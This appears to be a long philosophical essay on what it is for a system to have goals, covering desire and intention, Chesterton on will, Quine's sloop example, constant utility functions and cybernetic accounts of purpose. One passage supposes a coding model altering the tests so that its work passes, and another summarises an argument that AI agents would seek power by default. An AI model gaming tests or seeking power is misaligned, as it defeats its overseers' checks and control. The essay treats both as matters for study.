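# Goal-directedness: what it means for an agent to want something

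## What is asked when we ask whether something has goals

The English writer G. K. Chesterton remarked that "the essence of will is that it is particular", meaning that a person always wills one specific thing and gives up others. He was writing about human beings, but we can ask more generally what makes it true that something has a goal, and whether anything can want without wanting something in particular.

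Goal-directedness means behaving as one does because of a goal. People say that a commuter runs because she wants to catch a train, and that a mouse runs along a wall because it is after food. Engineers say that a torpedo seeks its target, and users of AI systems say that a program is trying to do something. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and AI researchers disagree about how many of these descriptions are literally true, largely because they disagree about what "because of a goal" has to mean.

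A goal is an outcome, or a condition on outcomes, that a system's behaviour is directed at. A system here can be anything from a marble to a person. Catching the 8:15 train is a goal, and so is getting to work before nine, which can be achieved in many different ways.

### Three questions in one

"Does it have goals?" can mean at least three things: whether the system has any goal, which goal it has, and how strongly or how competently it pursues that goal. People often answer one of these questions as if they had also answered another.

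How well something achieves a result is poor evidence of whether it has that result as a goal. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win just as much as the champion does, although if their moves were random, nothing in the play would give an observer a reason to think they wanted to win. A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl every time, and hardly anyone thinks it wants to be there.

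We can also be sure that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. A woman walking briskly up the street may be heading for the station or the pub next to it, and her walk so far fits both. If a thermostat has a goal at all, it may be to keep the room at 20 degrees or to keep its sensor at 20 degrees. The two temperatures usually match, but a candle under the sensor would keep the heating off in a cold room.

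On the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, a person would act on it rather than the other when she believes that a separate action would satisfy each and that she cannot have both. Even with this definition, an observer cannot infer a desire's strength directly from effort. A parent does less for a child when sleepy or in low spirits, but it would be odd to conclude that the parent cares less about the child's welfare then.

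### The basic terms

A desire is a mental state of wanting something, and it is satisfied if that thing comes about. If Nora wants tea, the object of her desire is the tea, or more exactly her drinking some. The object need not exist, since a child can want a unicorn, and it need not be specific, since a traveller can want something to read without having any book in mind. "Desire" is a narrower term than "goal". Whether something without a mind can have a goal is disputed, and the choice of terms should not settle the question.

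A satisfaction condition is what would have to be the case for a desire or goal to be fulfilled. "Nora wants tea" leaves this condition vague, since she might want to own a cup or to drink one, and either soon or someday. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and its point is that there is a fact about which of these would satisfy her, presumably drinking a cup soon. Much the same is true of an owl hunting a vole, although the owl has no words for what it wants. The condition can also be much more specific than the words used to report it. If the tea is stale or laced with arsenic, Nora may protest that she didn't get what she wanted. A desire is satisfied when its condition is met, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If Nora wants her friend's ship to arrive safely and it does, her desire is satisfied even if she never hears the news.

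A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, or how likely it is to do each thing. "Take the umbrella when the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. It describes behaviour but not the reasons for it, so a man who hates getting wet and a man who is humouring his wife may follow the same one.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Nora's might assign 10 to tea, 6 to coffee and 0 to no drink. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Nora, a café with an even chance of serving tea or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the 6 for a certain coffee. If every outcome had the same utility, every action would have the same expected utility. A goal that every possible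 outcome satisfies equally is called a trivial goal.

### Wishing, wanting, intending, willing

Wishes are the least demanding of these states, because a person can wish for something without being moved to act. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that it makes sense to wish for immortality but would be silly to claim to choose it. People also wish for things their own efforts cannot affect, such as a particular athlete's victory. For Aristotle, we choose only what we think we could bring about ourselves, and choice concerns means more than ends. We wish to be healthy, for example, and choose the actions that will make us healthy.

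A desire ordinarily inclines a person to act, though she may not act on it. Someone can want to scream at her boss and have firmly decided not to. The boundary between wishing and wanting is less clear, and people don't distinguish the two sharply in everyday speech.

The line between desire and intention is sharper. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how people draw it when interpreting one another. They proposed that people consider the attitude's content (one can want anything but intend only one's own actions), its role in reasoning (desires are inputs and intentions are outputs) and the commitment involved. To test this, they asked students to fill in missing verbs from a list. For "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight!", 94 per cent chose "want" or "hope". When "you" was removed, so that the sentence was about the speaker's own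 return, 82 per cent chose "intend" or "plan". Signs of commitment also had a large effect. In a sentence about a woman who might move to Europe, 84 per cent chose a verb of intention if she had already given notice, compared with 15 per cent if the move was a childhood dream for "some day". These findings concern how people use the concepts, and Malle and Knobe deliberately set aside what desires and intentions really are.

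Still, the distinction has some use outside the questionnaire. A person can want to hear a talk at three and also want to go running at three without making a mistake, but it would be a mistake to intend to do both. An intention is therefore more than the strongest desire of the moment, because it includes a commitment. Michael Bratman has stressed this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes it up. The commitment can exist before any visible step, as when a reviewer intends to write about a book that she has not yet opened.

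In Chesterton's remark, "will" means a settled choice of one course over others, which is much closer to an intention than to a wish. Goals differ in kind from all of these states. By Malle and Knobe's criteria, a woman who buys a lottery ticket "with the intention of winning" does not intend to win, because winning is not an action under her control. She intends to buy the ticket, and winning is her goal.

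### Direction of fit

Nora can believe that there is tea in the cupboard, and she can also want there to be tea in the cupboard. If the cupboard turns out to be empty, she should change her belief to fit the facts, but satisfying her desire requires changing the facts by putting tea in the cupboard. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

The standard illustration of the difference between belief and desire comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (Anscombe, quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the mistake is in the record. *Intention* (Thompson 1998) describes the difference by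 how each man fixes a mismatch. The detective changes his record, and the shopper changes what is in his basket. A belief is like the detective's record and should match the world. A desire is like the shopping list and is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

This picture has proved hard to turn into a definition. Michael Smith suggested that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring it about. Sobel and Copp reply with a driver on a hot day who sees what look like puddles ahead but never stops believing that the road is dry. So an appearance alone does not remove a belief. Requiring the person to accept the appearance as accurate would make the definition circular, because accepting it is believing it. Sobel and Copp also describe a fan who supports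 the San Francisco 49ers only until they start losing. Her desire that they do well disappears on contrary evidence, as a belief is supposed to.

Saying that beliefs *ought* to fit the world, while the world ought to fit desires, doesn't help much either. This version has to distinguish being true from being satisfied, which is close to the difference between beliefs and desires that it was meant to explain.

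The objections seem strong against attempts to use direction of fit to define belief and desire in more basic terms. They are weaker against the contrast itself, which is still useful to look for. Even a thermostat has a reading, which is supposed to match the room's temperature, and a setting, which the room's temperature is supposed to match. This doesn't settle whether the setting is anything like a desire.

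### Six cases

An account of goals is only as good as its verdicts, and the following cases are hard in different ways.

- A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It gets there from any starting point on the side, and it returns if somebody nudges it. An account on which the marble has a goal has probably let in too much.
- A thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. Unlike the marble, it has a part that fixes the temperature at which the room ends up, and its owner can change that temperature by turning a dial.
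- A target-seeking torpedo picks up the sound of a ship and steers towards it, turning when the ship turns. Its designers certainly had a goal. The question is whether the torpedo has one too.
- A mouse looks for cheese. It tries another passage when the usual one is blocked, and it may go on looking in a house that contains no cheese at all.
- A person wants things, says so, is sometimes wrong about it, and can want for years what she never does anything to get.
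- A language model receives a task. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Suppose a user asks one to repair a faulty program until it passes its tests, and the model edits the code, reads the error messages and edits again. There are several candidates for the goal (passing the tests, giving the user a working program, producing the kind of output that training rewarded), and it is also possible that only the user has one.

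In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James divided such a list in two. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an inverted jar, but a frog in the same position explores until it finds the way down and out. James summed up the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means", and took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to be the mark of a mind.

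The marble belongs with the filings, because a dent in the side of the bowl will hold it as the card holds them. The mouse belongs with Romeo and the frog. Other cases are harder to classify. James also reported that a headless frog will wipe acid from its right knee with its right foot and, if the experimenter has amputated that foot, will often use the left one instead. Some physiologists concluded that there was purpose in the spinal cord. The torpedo is also hard to classify, since it adjusts its course as the ship moves, yet a simple one would run straight into a sandbank between them.

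### What depends on the answer

Whether something has goals matters most immediately for prediction. Malle and Knobe point out that the best way to know what somebody will do this evening is to know her intentions. Knowing what she wants is less exact but applies to many more situations. It also lets others help her by suggesting another route to the same end, or hinder her by trying to block every route. The same is true of the language model. If it edits the program because it has the goal of passing the tests, we should expect it to look for another way when the obvious one is closed, perhaps by altering the tests. We have no such reason to expect this if it only has a habit of making certain kinds of edit.

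Whether we can blame something also depends on whether it has goals. Courts treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) explains the difference by three conditions that the planner normally meets and the sleepwalker does not: being an intentional agent, able to act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires; having alternative courses of action; and controlling one's actions through those beliefs and desires. List ties free will, and with it responsibility, to all three. On this view, a system would need goals to be open to blame, but goals alone would not be enough.

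List proposes to apply the same conditions to AI systems, and argues that being made of mindless parts cannot disqualify them, because humans are made of mindless cells. List does not try to settle whether any present system meets the conditions, but the argument makes that a substantive question. An engineer who says that a model's objective is to please its users may be describing the model literally or speaking loosely about how a company trained it, and the two readings support different expectations and different complaints.

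Most accounts of what it takes to have a goal belong to one of four families. Some theorists define goals by behaviour, so that a system has a goal if it steers towards a certain end state from many starting points and despite disturbances. Others define a system's goal by its history, as whatever effect natural selection, design or training favoured, so that the system is as it is because earlier versions produced that effect. A third view, closer to common sense, is that goals are internal states of desire that combine with beliefs to cause action. Those who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a goal when treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is the best way to predict and explain what it does.

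## Whether there can be a will with no object

The remark that will is particular comes from Chesterton's *Orthodoxy* (1908), his account of how he came to believe in Christianity. In one chapter, "The Suicide of Thought", he attacks modern philosophies that he thought destroyed themselves. Towards the end he turns to writers who had given up on reason and trusted in will instead. He supposes that this fashion began with the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, and he finds it in the playwright Bernard Shaw and the poet John Davidson.

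According to Chesterton, Shaw rejected the old idea that people act for the sake of happiness. In Shaw's view, a man says "I want jam", not "Jam will make me happy". Chesterton objects that this discards a way of judging actions without replacing it. We can discuss whether a man who jumped over a cliff was aiming at happiness, but not whether he jumped from will. Every action comes from will, so praising an action for showing will is only saying that it is an action.

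Chesterton then imagines Shaw telling him "Will something". He thinks this amounts to "I do not mind what you will", and therefore to "I have no will in the matter". He concludes that nobody can admire will in general, because will is always particular. Davidson wants humanity to want something, but Chesterton replies that it already wants ordinary morality, which is what Davidson is rebelling against.

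Chesterton also says that every act of will is "an act of self-limitation". A man who marries one woman gives up all the others, and a man who becomes King of England gives up the post of Beadle (a minor parish officer) in Brompton. The Jacobins of the French Revolution achieved something solid because they wanted to have votes and not to have titles. The chapter ends with a follower of Tolstoy and a follower of Nietzsche at a crossroads. The first hates all the roads and the second likes them all, so neither goes anywhere, but Joan of Arc chose a path and went down it.

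Chesterton says that will is "particular", which requires only that a person favour something over something else. He does not say that will must have a target, which suggests an end state after which the effort stops. A woman out for a stroll with nowhere to get to has no target in this sense. The philosopher Kieran Setiya calls such activities atelic, meaning that they don't aim at their own completion. The woman's will is still particular, because she is strolling rather than staying in or taking the bus.

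### Testing the premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To will is to prefer one course of action to others.
2. To prefer one course is to reject others.
3. So a will that rejects nothing is not a will.

The conclusion follows, so any weakness must be in the premises. Chesterton offers premise 1 as a definition of will, but some cases don't fit it easily. A passenger on a non-stop train may be willing to go to York, although she can't go anywhere else until the train stops. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of tomatoes does not prefer that tin to the other. Both people still have a preference. The passenger would rather be going to York than anywhere else, and the shopper would rather have tomatoes than go without. But neither preference is between the options available at the time. Premise 1 still holds if preferences can concern unavailable outcomes and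 a person need not prefer every detail of what she does.

Premise 2 depends on what "reject" means. It could mean giving something up, ranking it lower, or wanting not to have it. A man who leaves Wimbledon for Rome gives up Wimbledon and presumably ranks it lower, but he may still miss it. Chesterton writes that whoever chooses anything rejects "everything else", which is too strong in any of these senses, since a man can choose Rome without rejecting coffee. Later in the chapter Chesterton says "almost everything", but that is still stronger than necessary, because the argument works if the person ranks at least one possibility below what she wills.

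In this weaker form the argument also covers wanting. Suppose someone wants to hear a talk and also wants to go running, but both are at the same hour. They have not yet rejected either, but wanting to hear the talk still involves favouring hearing it over missing it, other things being equal.

The man who likes all the roads is a poor illustration of the argument. If he likes them equally, and likes walking better than standing still, he should pick one at random and set off. He lacks a will only if standing still is as good to him as any of the roads. Even then, we have no reason to expect him to stay, because he has no preference between staying and leaving. He might wander down one road and turn back halfway. The man who hates all the roads, by contrast, stays at the crossroads because he prefers it.

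I also doubt

 that the order "Will something" is as empty as Chesterton makes it. Suppose a friend says it to someone who has spent a month in bed caring about nothing. The friend does not mind what the other person wills, but minds a good deal whether he wills anything. "Eat something", said to a child who is refusing supper, works in the same way. So "I do not mind what you will" does not imply "I have no will in the matter". The reply works against Davidson only because Chesterton assumes that people already will something, in which case they have obeyed the order before hearing it. He is right, though, that nobody can obey it without going beyond it and willing one thing or another.

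### Schopenhauer and Nietzsche

Chesterton lists Arthur Schopenhauer with Tolstoy, Nietzsche and Shaw among the philosophers whose systems he thinks will collapse. Schopenhauer is the obvious test of Chesterton's argument, because he held that will has no final aim. In his view, the world we perceive in space and time is the appearance of something that each of us knows from the inside as will. A person's decisions, the growth of a plant and the fall of a stone are all manifestations of this will, and nothing could ever satisfy it. Even if all the matter in the universe came together in one lump, he argues, gravity would go on pressing it inwards. A plant grows from seed to fruit, and the fruit contains a seed that starts the process again. People expect each thing they want to end their wanting, but they lose interest soon after they get it.

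Schopenhauer anticipated the objection that every will is a will towards something. He replied that this is true of each particular act of will but not of will as a whole. A man can explain why he does each thing he does, but if asked why he wills at all, he would have no answer and the question would seem meaningless to him. Schopenhauer compared this with the forces of nature. A particular stone falls because the earth is near, but gravity itself has no cause.

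This is logically consistent. Every act of will can have an end without all of them sharing one, just as every person has a mother without everybody sharing the same mother. So Schopenhauer and Chesterton agree about particular acts. Even gravity is particular in Chesterton's sense, since Schopenhauer describes it as striving inwards and not outwards. It has a direction, though no state of the world would complete its striving.

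Schopenhauer holds that only will as a whole, which he places outside space and time, has no direction of any kind. If this will favours nothing over anything else, it is hard to see what it has in common with wanting jam. He could answer that he is describing what underlies wanting, which need not be a kind of wanting itself. That answer seems fair, but it means he has not given an example of a want without an object.

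Chesterton is less fair to Nietzsche, whose follower supposedly thinks that all special actions are good. In *On the Genealogy of Morals*, Nietzsche says that the human will "requires a goal" and would rather will nothingness than not will. He is discussing the ascetic ideal, a life of self-denial. People could bear suffering, he argues, but not without an explanation for it. The ascetic ideal explained their suffering in terms of guilt. It brought new suffering and turned people against their senses, happiness and life, but it gave them something to will.

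Willing nothingness is different from not willing. An ascetic who longs to be free of the body and its pleasures has an object, and rejects nearly everything else for its sake. So Nietzsche agrees with Chesterton that a will needs something to aim at, and his long attack on one ideal hardly fits Chesterton's charge that he likes all the roads. Chesterton would have had a better case against another line in the essay, which says that at first it did not matter where, why or how man willed, because "the will itself was saved". This comes close to valuing will in general, but Nietzsche is explaining how an ideal he opposes took hold, not advising anyone to will just anything. Shaw's example also meets Chesterton's demand for a particular object, since his man wants jam.

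### Restlessness and boredom

If the human will needs a goal, people without one should feel the lack, and often they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom*, Schopenhauer may have been the first Western thinker to define boredom, which he called a "tame longing without any particular object". He thought life swings like a pendulum between the misery of wanting things and the boredom of having got them. His definition seems to describe a will with no object, which Chesterton ruled out.

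*What Does Boredom Do to Us* quotes Tolstoy's definition of boredom as "a desire for desires". This desire has an object, which is to want something. The bored man is in effect telling himself to will something. He doesn't care what it is, but he will be dissatisfied until he wants something.

Some restless people want to get away from where they are. The Roman philosopher Seneca described men who make one journey after another and ask how long they must endure the same things. They will go anywhere else, but want to leave once they arrive. Kierkegaard found it strange that boredom could drive people to act, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, boredom repels where desire attracts. But repulsion is selective too, since someone who only wants to get out of a room still rejects one thing, staying in it.

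There may also be an object that the person cannot identify. The Philosophical Society quotes the writer Healy, who describes severe boredom as a nagging desire for something unknown. A hungry baby similarly cries without knowing that it needs milk. Trial and error can sometimes reveal the object. If a man is still restless after taking up golf but stops being restless when he takes up the piano, that is some evidence of what he was missing.

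Some restlessness may fit none of these descriptions. Suppose a man paces the kitchen and wouldn't recognise anything, even feeling calmer, as what he was after. It is more natural to say that agitation makes him move without a goal than to insist that he must want something, since our only evidence of the want would be the pacing. There is a reason to refuse to call a state a desire whenever we can't find an object for it, though this may look like cheating because no case could then count against Chesterton. Knowing what somebody desires lets us say what would satisfy him and what he might try next if something got in his way, and we can't say either from knowing only that the man is agitated.

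In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the distinction between means and ends, and connects boredom with a lack of final ends, which are things a person values for their own sake. According to the summary in Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, he thinks final ends give our activities direction and make them seem important, and a life without any would be one of indifference and boredom. People who have ends can still be bored, since the work those ends require can be dull or demand too much. An essay in Philosophy Now adds that people can be bored by things that matter to them, and that a bored holidaymaker is bored during the holiday itself, not just while packing or travelling.

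Frankfurt's point about what is good for people gives us a reason to care whether someone has final ends, even before we know what those ends are. In that sense, contrary to Chesterton, we can value will in general. A daughter may hope that her widowed father will find something to care about, with no view on whether it should be gardening or local politics. But her father can't acquire a final end just by seeing that having one would be useful. If he collects stamps to escape boredom, the stamps are a means, at least until he begins to care about them for their own sake.

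### Five ways of wanting a sloop

"No particular object" can mean several things, and a distinction drawn by the American philosopher W. V. Quine helps to separate them. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" has two senses. (A sloop is a sailing boat with one mast.) In the relational sense there is a certain sloop that I want, perhaps the blue one in the harbour. In the notional sense I want "mere relief from slooplessness", and any sloop will do. If ∃x means "there is an x such that", the two senses are:

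- Relational: ∃x (x is a sloop and I want x)
- Notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop and I have x)

Wanting a sloop can mean that there is a sloop one wants, or that one wishes there were a sloop one owned. Only the first sense, the relational one, implies that a sloop exists. Hunting has the same two senses. A sportsman hunting lions in Africa is not usually after a particular lion, though he would be if he were hunting one that had escaped from a circus.

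Sainsbury, in *Intentionality without Exotica*, argues that two senses are not enough. Jack orders a sloop, the *Mary Jane*, and signs a contract with the shipyard, which never builds her. Jack does not want just any sloop. If he were shown another one, he could truthfully say that it wasn't the one he wanted. Yet there is no sloop that he wants. In Sainsbury's view, Jack is thinking with the kind of concept that people use for individual things, but nothing corresponds to it. We need not suppose that Jack stands in some relation to a non-existent boat.

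Adding two further possibilities gives five cases in which a person might be said to want no particular sloop, or no particular thing.

| Case | Jack's state | What would satisfy it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object | He is restless, and nothing would count as what he is after | The question does not arise | Nothing |
| Non-existent object | He wants the *Mary Jane* | Having the *Mary Jane* | Having only some other sloop, or none |
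| Unspecific object | He wants a sloop, and any sloop will do | Having any sloop | Having no sloop |
| Undecided object | He wants either the blue sloop or the white one, and has not made up his mind | Having the one he settles on | Having neither |
| Object that anything satisfies | He wants whatever happens to happen | Every outcome | Nothing |

An unspecific object is different from an undecided one, though the two are easy to confuse. If any sloop will do, a dealer can satisfy Jack by delivering one, and Jack has nothing left to decide. If he is torn between the blue sloop and the white one, delivering the blue one may not satisfy him, because he may conclude that he wanted the white. Both desires rule something out, as does the desire for the *Mary Jane*, so none of them is an exception to Chesterton's argument. A will that rules something out is particular in his sense, even if it isn't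 for a specific sloop.

Even a desire for a real and definite thing depends on how the person thinks of it. In Quine's example, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy but doesn't suspect a man he once saw at the beach, because he doesn't know they are the same man. Quine notes that wishing and striving raise the same difficulty as believing. Ralph might want the man in the brown hat arrested and the man from the beach left alone. If we describe both wishes as being about this one man, Ralph seems to want him both arrested and left alone. Ralph's wishes are definite enough, but to state them properly we have to say how he thinks of the man in each.

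A state with no object and a wish for whatever happens both rule nothing out, but for different reasons. A state with no object, such as Schopenhauer's will as a whole, has no satisfaction condition, so it makes no sense to ask whether someone in that state got what he wanted. A wish for whatever happens does have a satisfaction condition, and every outcome meets it. Someone who truly had no will in the matter, but still said he wanted something, could only have a wish of this second kind. Real examples are hard to find, since even a man who says he would like "anything" for his birthday does not mean to include things he would dislike.

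### The constant utility function

Let O be the set of all possible outcomes, and let G be the set of outcomes that satisfy a certain goal. If G contains everything in O, the goal is trivial. A goal favours some outcomes over others only if G contains at least one outcome in O and leaves out at least one. "Possible" here means possible as far as the system can tell. Otherwise a mouse looking for cheese in a house without any would count as having no real goal.

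Suppose Jack can go to the boatyard or stay at home. If he goes, he has a 60 per cent chance of getting a sloop, a 30 per cent chance of some other boat and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. If he stays at home, he gets nothing. Each outcome that satisfies his goal has a utility of 1, and every other outcome has a utility of 0. If he wants a sloop, going has an expected utility of 0.6 and staying has 0. If he wants any boat, going has 0.9 and staying has 0. If he wants whatever happens, every outcome satisfies his goal, so both options have an expected utility of 1.

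The same is true of any utility function that assigns one number, c, to every outcome. If an action leads to the various outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

p₁c + p₂c + … + pₙc = c(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) = c,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every action is then optimal, including burning down the boatyard. Somebody who learns that Jack maximises this function has learned nothing about what he will do.

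A single narrow preference is enough to escape this result. A woman whose only preference is not to be eaten by a bear rejects hardly any outcomes, but she will run when she sees a bear. The preference can also be weak. If Jack gives a sloop a utility of 0.001 and everything else 0, he will make the same choices as if the sloop had a utility of 1. If the sloop's utility were also 0, his utilities would no longer predict his choices. A goal can also be non-trivial and still give no guidance in a particular situation. Jack may want his team to win, but if he can't affect the match, the wish doesn't favour any of his options.

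Two recent papers differ in how they treat the constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals were. To represent ignorance about those goals, Tarsney imagines drawing an agent's utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or exclude any region of the space of possible functions. Tarsney also requires constant functions to have a probability of zero, because a system with such a function has, in effect, no final goals and does not seem to be a genuine agent. Tarsney notes that one could go further and treat these functions as impossible, but a probability of zero is simpler and is enough for the proofs.

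One of Tarsney's results shows why the condition matters. Suppose that more power would let an agent bring about every mixture of chances it could bring about with less, and also shift each mixture slightly in any direction. Money would have this effect if it improved the chances of success at everything. Tarsney proves that a randomly drawn agent would choose the extra power with probability 1. The proof takes the best mixture available with less power and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This step fails if the agent's utility function is constant, because no outcome is better than any other. An agent with a constant utility function would be indifferent to power and, under Tarsney's rule for breaking ties, would choose it half the time.

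In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group of agents, such as a network of AI systems, amounts to a single agent. In their framework, something is an agent relative to a utility function if it responds rationally to that function in every context. In the main version, this means its policy always has the highest expected utility available, given how everything else works. They point out that everything is an agent relative to a constant utility function. Describing something this way leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no predictions with any content. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts.

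This requirement does not quite match the distinction between constant and non-constant utility functions. A man who likes stairs so much that he would take them in any context has a strong preference, but he fails the test because his policy never changes. A device whose policy changed haphazardly between contexts would pass, even relative to a constant utility function, since every policy is optimal under that function. Tarsney's condition would classify both correctly because it concerns the utility function itself. But it helps only if we already know which function a system has, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues rely on a change in policy, which an observer might be able to detect.

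### A necessary condition

The part of Chesterton's argument that survives is that an agent wants something only if it favours at least one possible outcome over another. This holds even if the object is vague, undecided or non-existent, and even if the want is weak or impossible to complete.

This condition is not sufficient. The marble in the bowl meets it if we assign a utility of 1 to resting at the bottom and 0 to resting anywhere else, because that function is not constant and the marble maximises it. We could do the same for anything by observing its behaviour and then writing down a function that ranks that behaviour above all the alternatives. To have a goal, a system must behave as it does because of the outcome it favours. Gravity and the shape of the bowl already explain where the marble goes, so a preference for the bottom would add nothing.

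## Goals as end states that a system steers towards

The torpedo looks more purposeful than the marble because it corrects its course. According to accounts that define goals by behaviour, having a goal simply means correcting course in this way. An observer can check for this by watching the system, without knowing what it is made of or whether it has a mind.

### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the idea its classic form in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed studying objects only by their inputs, which are outside events that change the object, and their outputs, which are changes the object makes in its surroundings. They define behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, and then divide it in four steps.

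They first call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, as a running cat does. A thrown stone is passive because the thrower supplied the energy, and a soaring bird is passive because it uses energy that stays outside it in the moving air. This test excludes the marble, because gravity supplies its energy. But it also excludes a vulture gliding down to a carcass, even though the vulture seems to have a goal as much as any cat does.

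The next division separates random behaviour from purposeful behaviour, which "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this condition is contact with the ship.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors use this definition to reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands move in an orderly way without any final condition to reach. Someone can aim a gun at a target, but the gun works just as well when fired at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. By contrast, the torpedo has a target-seeking mechanism, so reaching the ship is part of how it works.

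Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that their definition is vague, and they defend the concept of purpose by appealing to human action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract. The three authors call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. This claim fits poorly with their method, which ignores physiology.

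The third division concerns feedback, which here means negative feedback, where the gap between the object's present state and the final state controls what the object does next so that the gap shrinks. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses this feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological. The snake needs signals from the frog only before it strikes, because the strike is over before nerve signals could alter it. The torpedo needs signals from its target all the way.

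Finally, they divide feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows a moving source, but a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's, and archery is harder still. This last division concerns how well something pursues a goal. Later writers took up the feedback step as an account of what it is to have a goal.

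### A thermostat with numbers

Take a unit that can both heat and cool a room, with its dial at 20 degrees. Every ten minutes it measures the error e, which is 20 minus the room's temperature, and changes the temperature by k times e. If we ignore heat leaking through the walls, the error left after one step is e − ke. After n steps it is

eₙ = (1 − k)ⁿe₀,

where e₀ is the error at the start. Suppose k is 0.5 and the room starts at 16 degrees. The temperature rises to 18, then 19, then 19.5. Somebody now opens a window for a minute, and the room drops to 17. The next two readings are 18.5 and 19.25.

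A heater on a timer, by contrast, adds 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, whatever the temperature is. In an undisturbed room that starts at 16 degrees, it produces the same readings as the first device. But after the window incident it has only half a degree left to add, and the room ends up at 17.5. An observer who never sees a disturbance therefore cannot tell the two devices apart. On this account, the first device is goal-directed partly because of what it would have done if things had gone differently.

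Feedback can also increase the error, which shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. If k is 2.5, the room goes from 16 degrees to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way until it misses its target. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient presumably still wants the water. The runaway heating unit is harder to classify, because it follows the same rule as the working one but never gets closer to 20 degrees. Whether it still has its goal depends on whether a goal requires corrections to work or only to be attempted.

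The thermostat also shows that the 1943 definition is too narrow. The thermostat's goal, twenty degrees, is not another object or event, and the signals come from the room, not from the goal. The torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, so "signals from the goal" makes sense there only if "the goal" is taken to mean the ship itself.

### Taylor's objections

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was also too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that a still object counts as behaving if the things around it move. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading it is hard to exclude the clock, because a clock that nobody winds will eventually stop, and its final condition will have a definite relation to the moment it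 stops.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. I think this is his most serious objection. The torpedo's run ends in contact, an explosion and a wrecked torpedo, and we choose contact or the explosion as the goal because we know what navies want.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Their best argument, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, concerns a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, were steering it.

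Whether the car has a driver or steers itself makes very little difference to the man on the road, since he should dodge in the same way. But the example assumes that the two cars behave alike, and they may do so only for a while. If the man climbs a wall, the driver may get out and chase him on foot, or may see his face and realise that he is the wrong man. The mechanical car will do neither unless its designer has provided for it. The example therefore shows that we can describe a stretch of behaviour in the same terms whoever or whatever produces it, but not that the same thing makes both cars' behaviour purposeful.

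In the same reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle, could be purposeful. This lets the vulture's behaviour count as purposeful again, but it also removes their reason for excluding the marble's. They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of his own. Taylor accepted the criticism and offered one based on beliefs and desires, using "belief" broadly. In this sense, a man whose chair collapses had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

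### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers kept the idea of steering and tried to state it more exactly. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite concentrated on plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. A mouse is plastic in this sense if it can reach the cheese through the kitchen, or along a pipe when the kitchen door is shut. The concept does not depend on any view about mechanisms. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses it to define a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would say does not exist.

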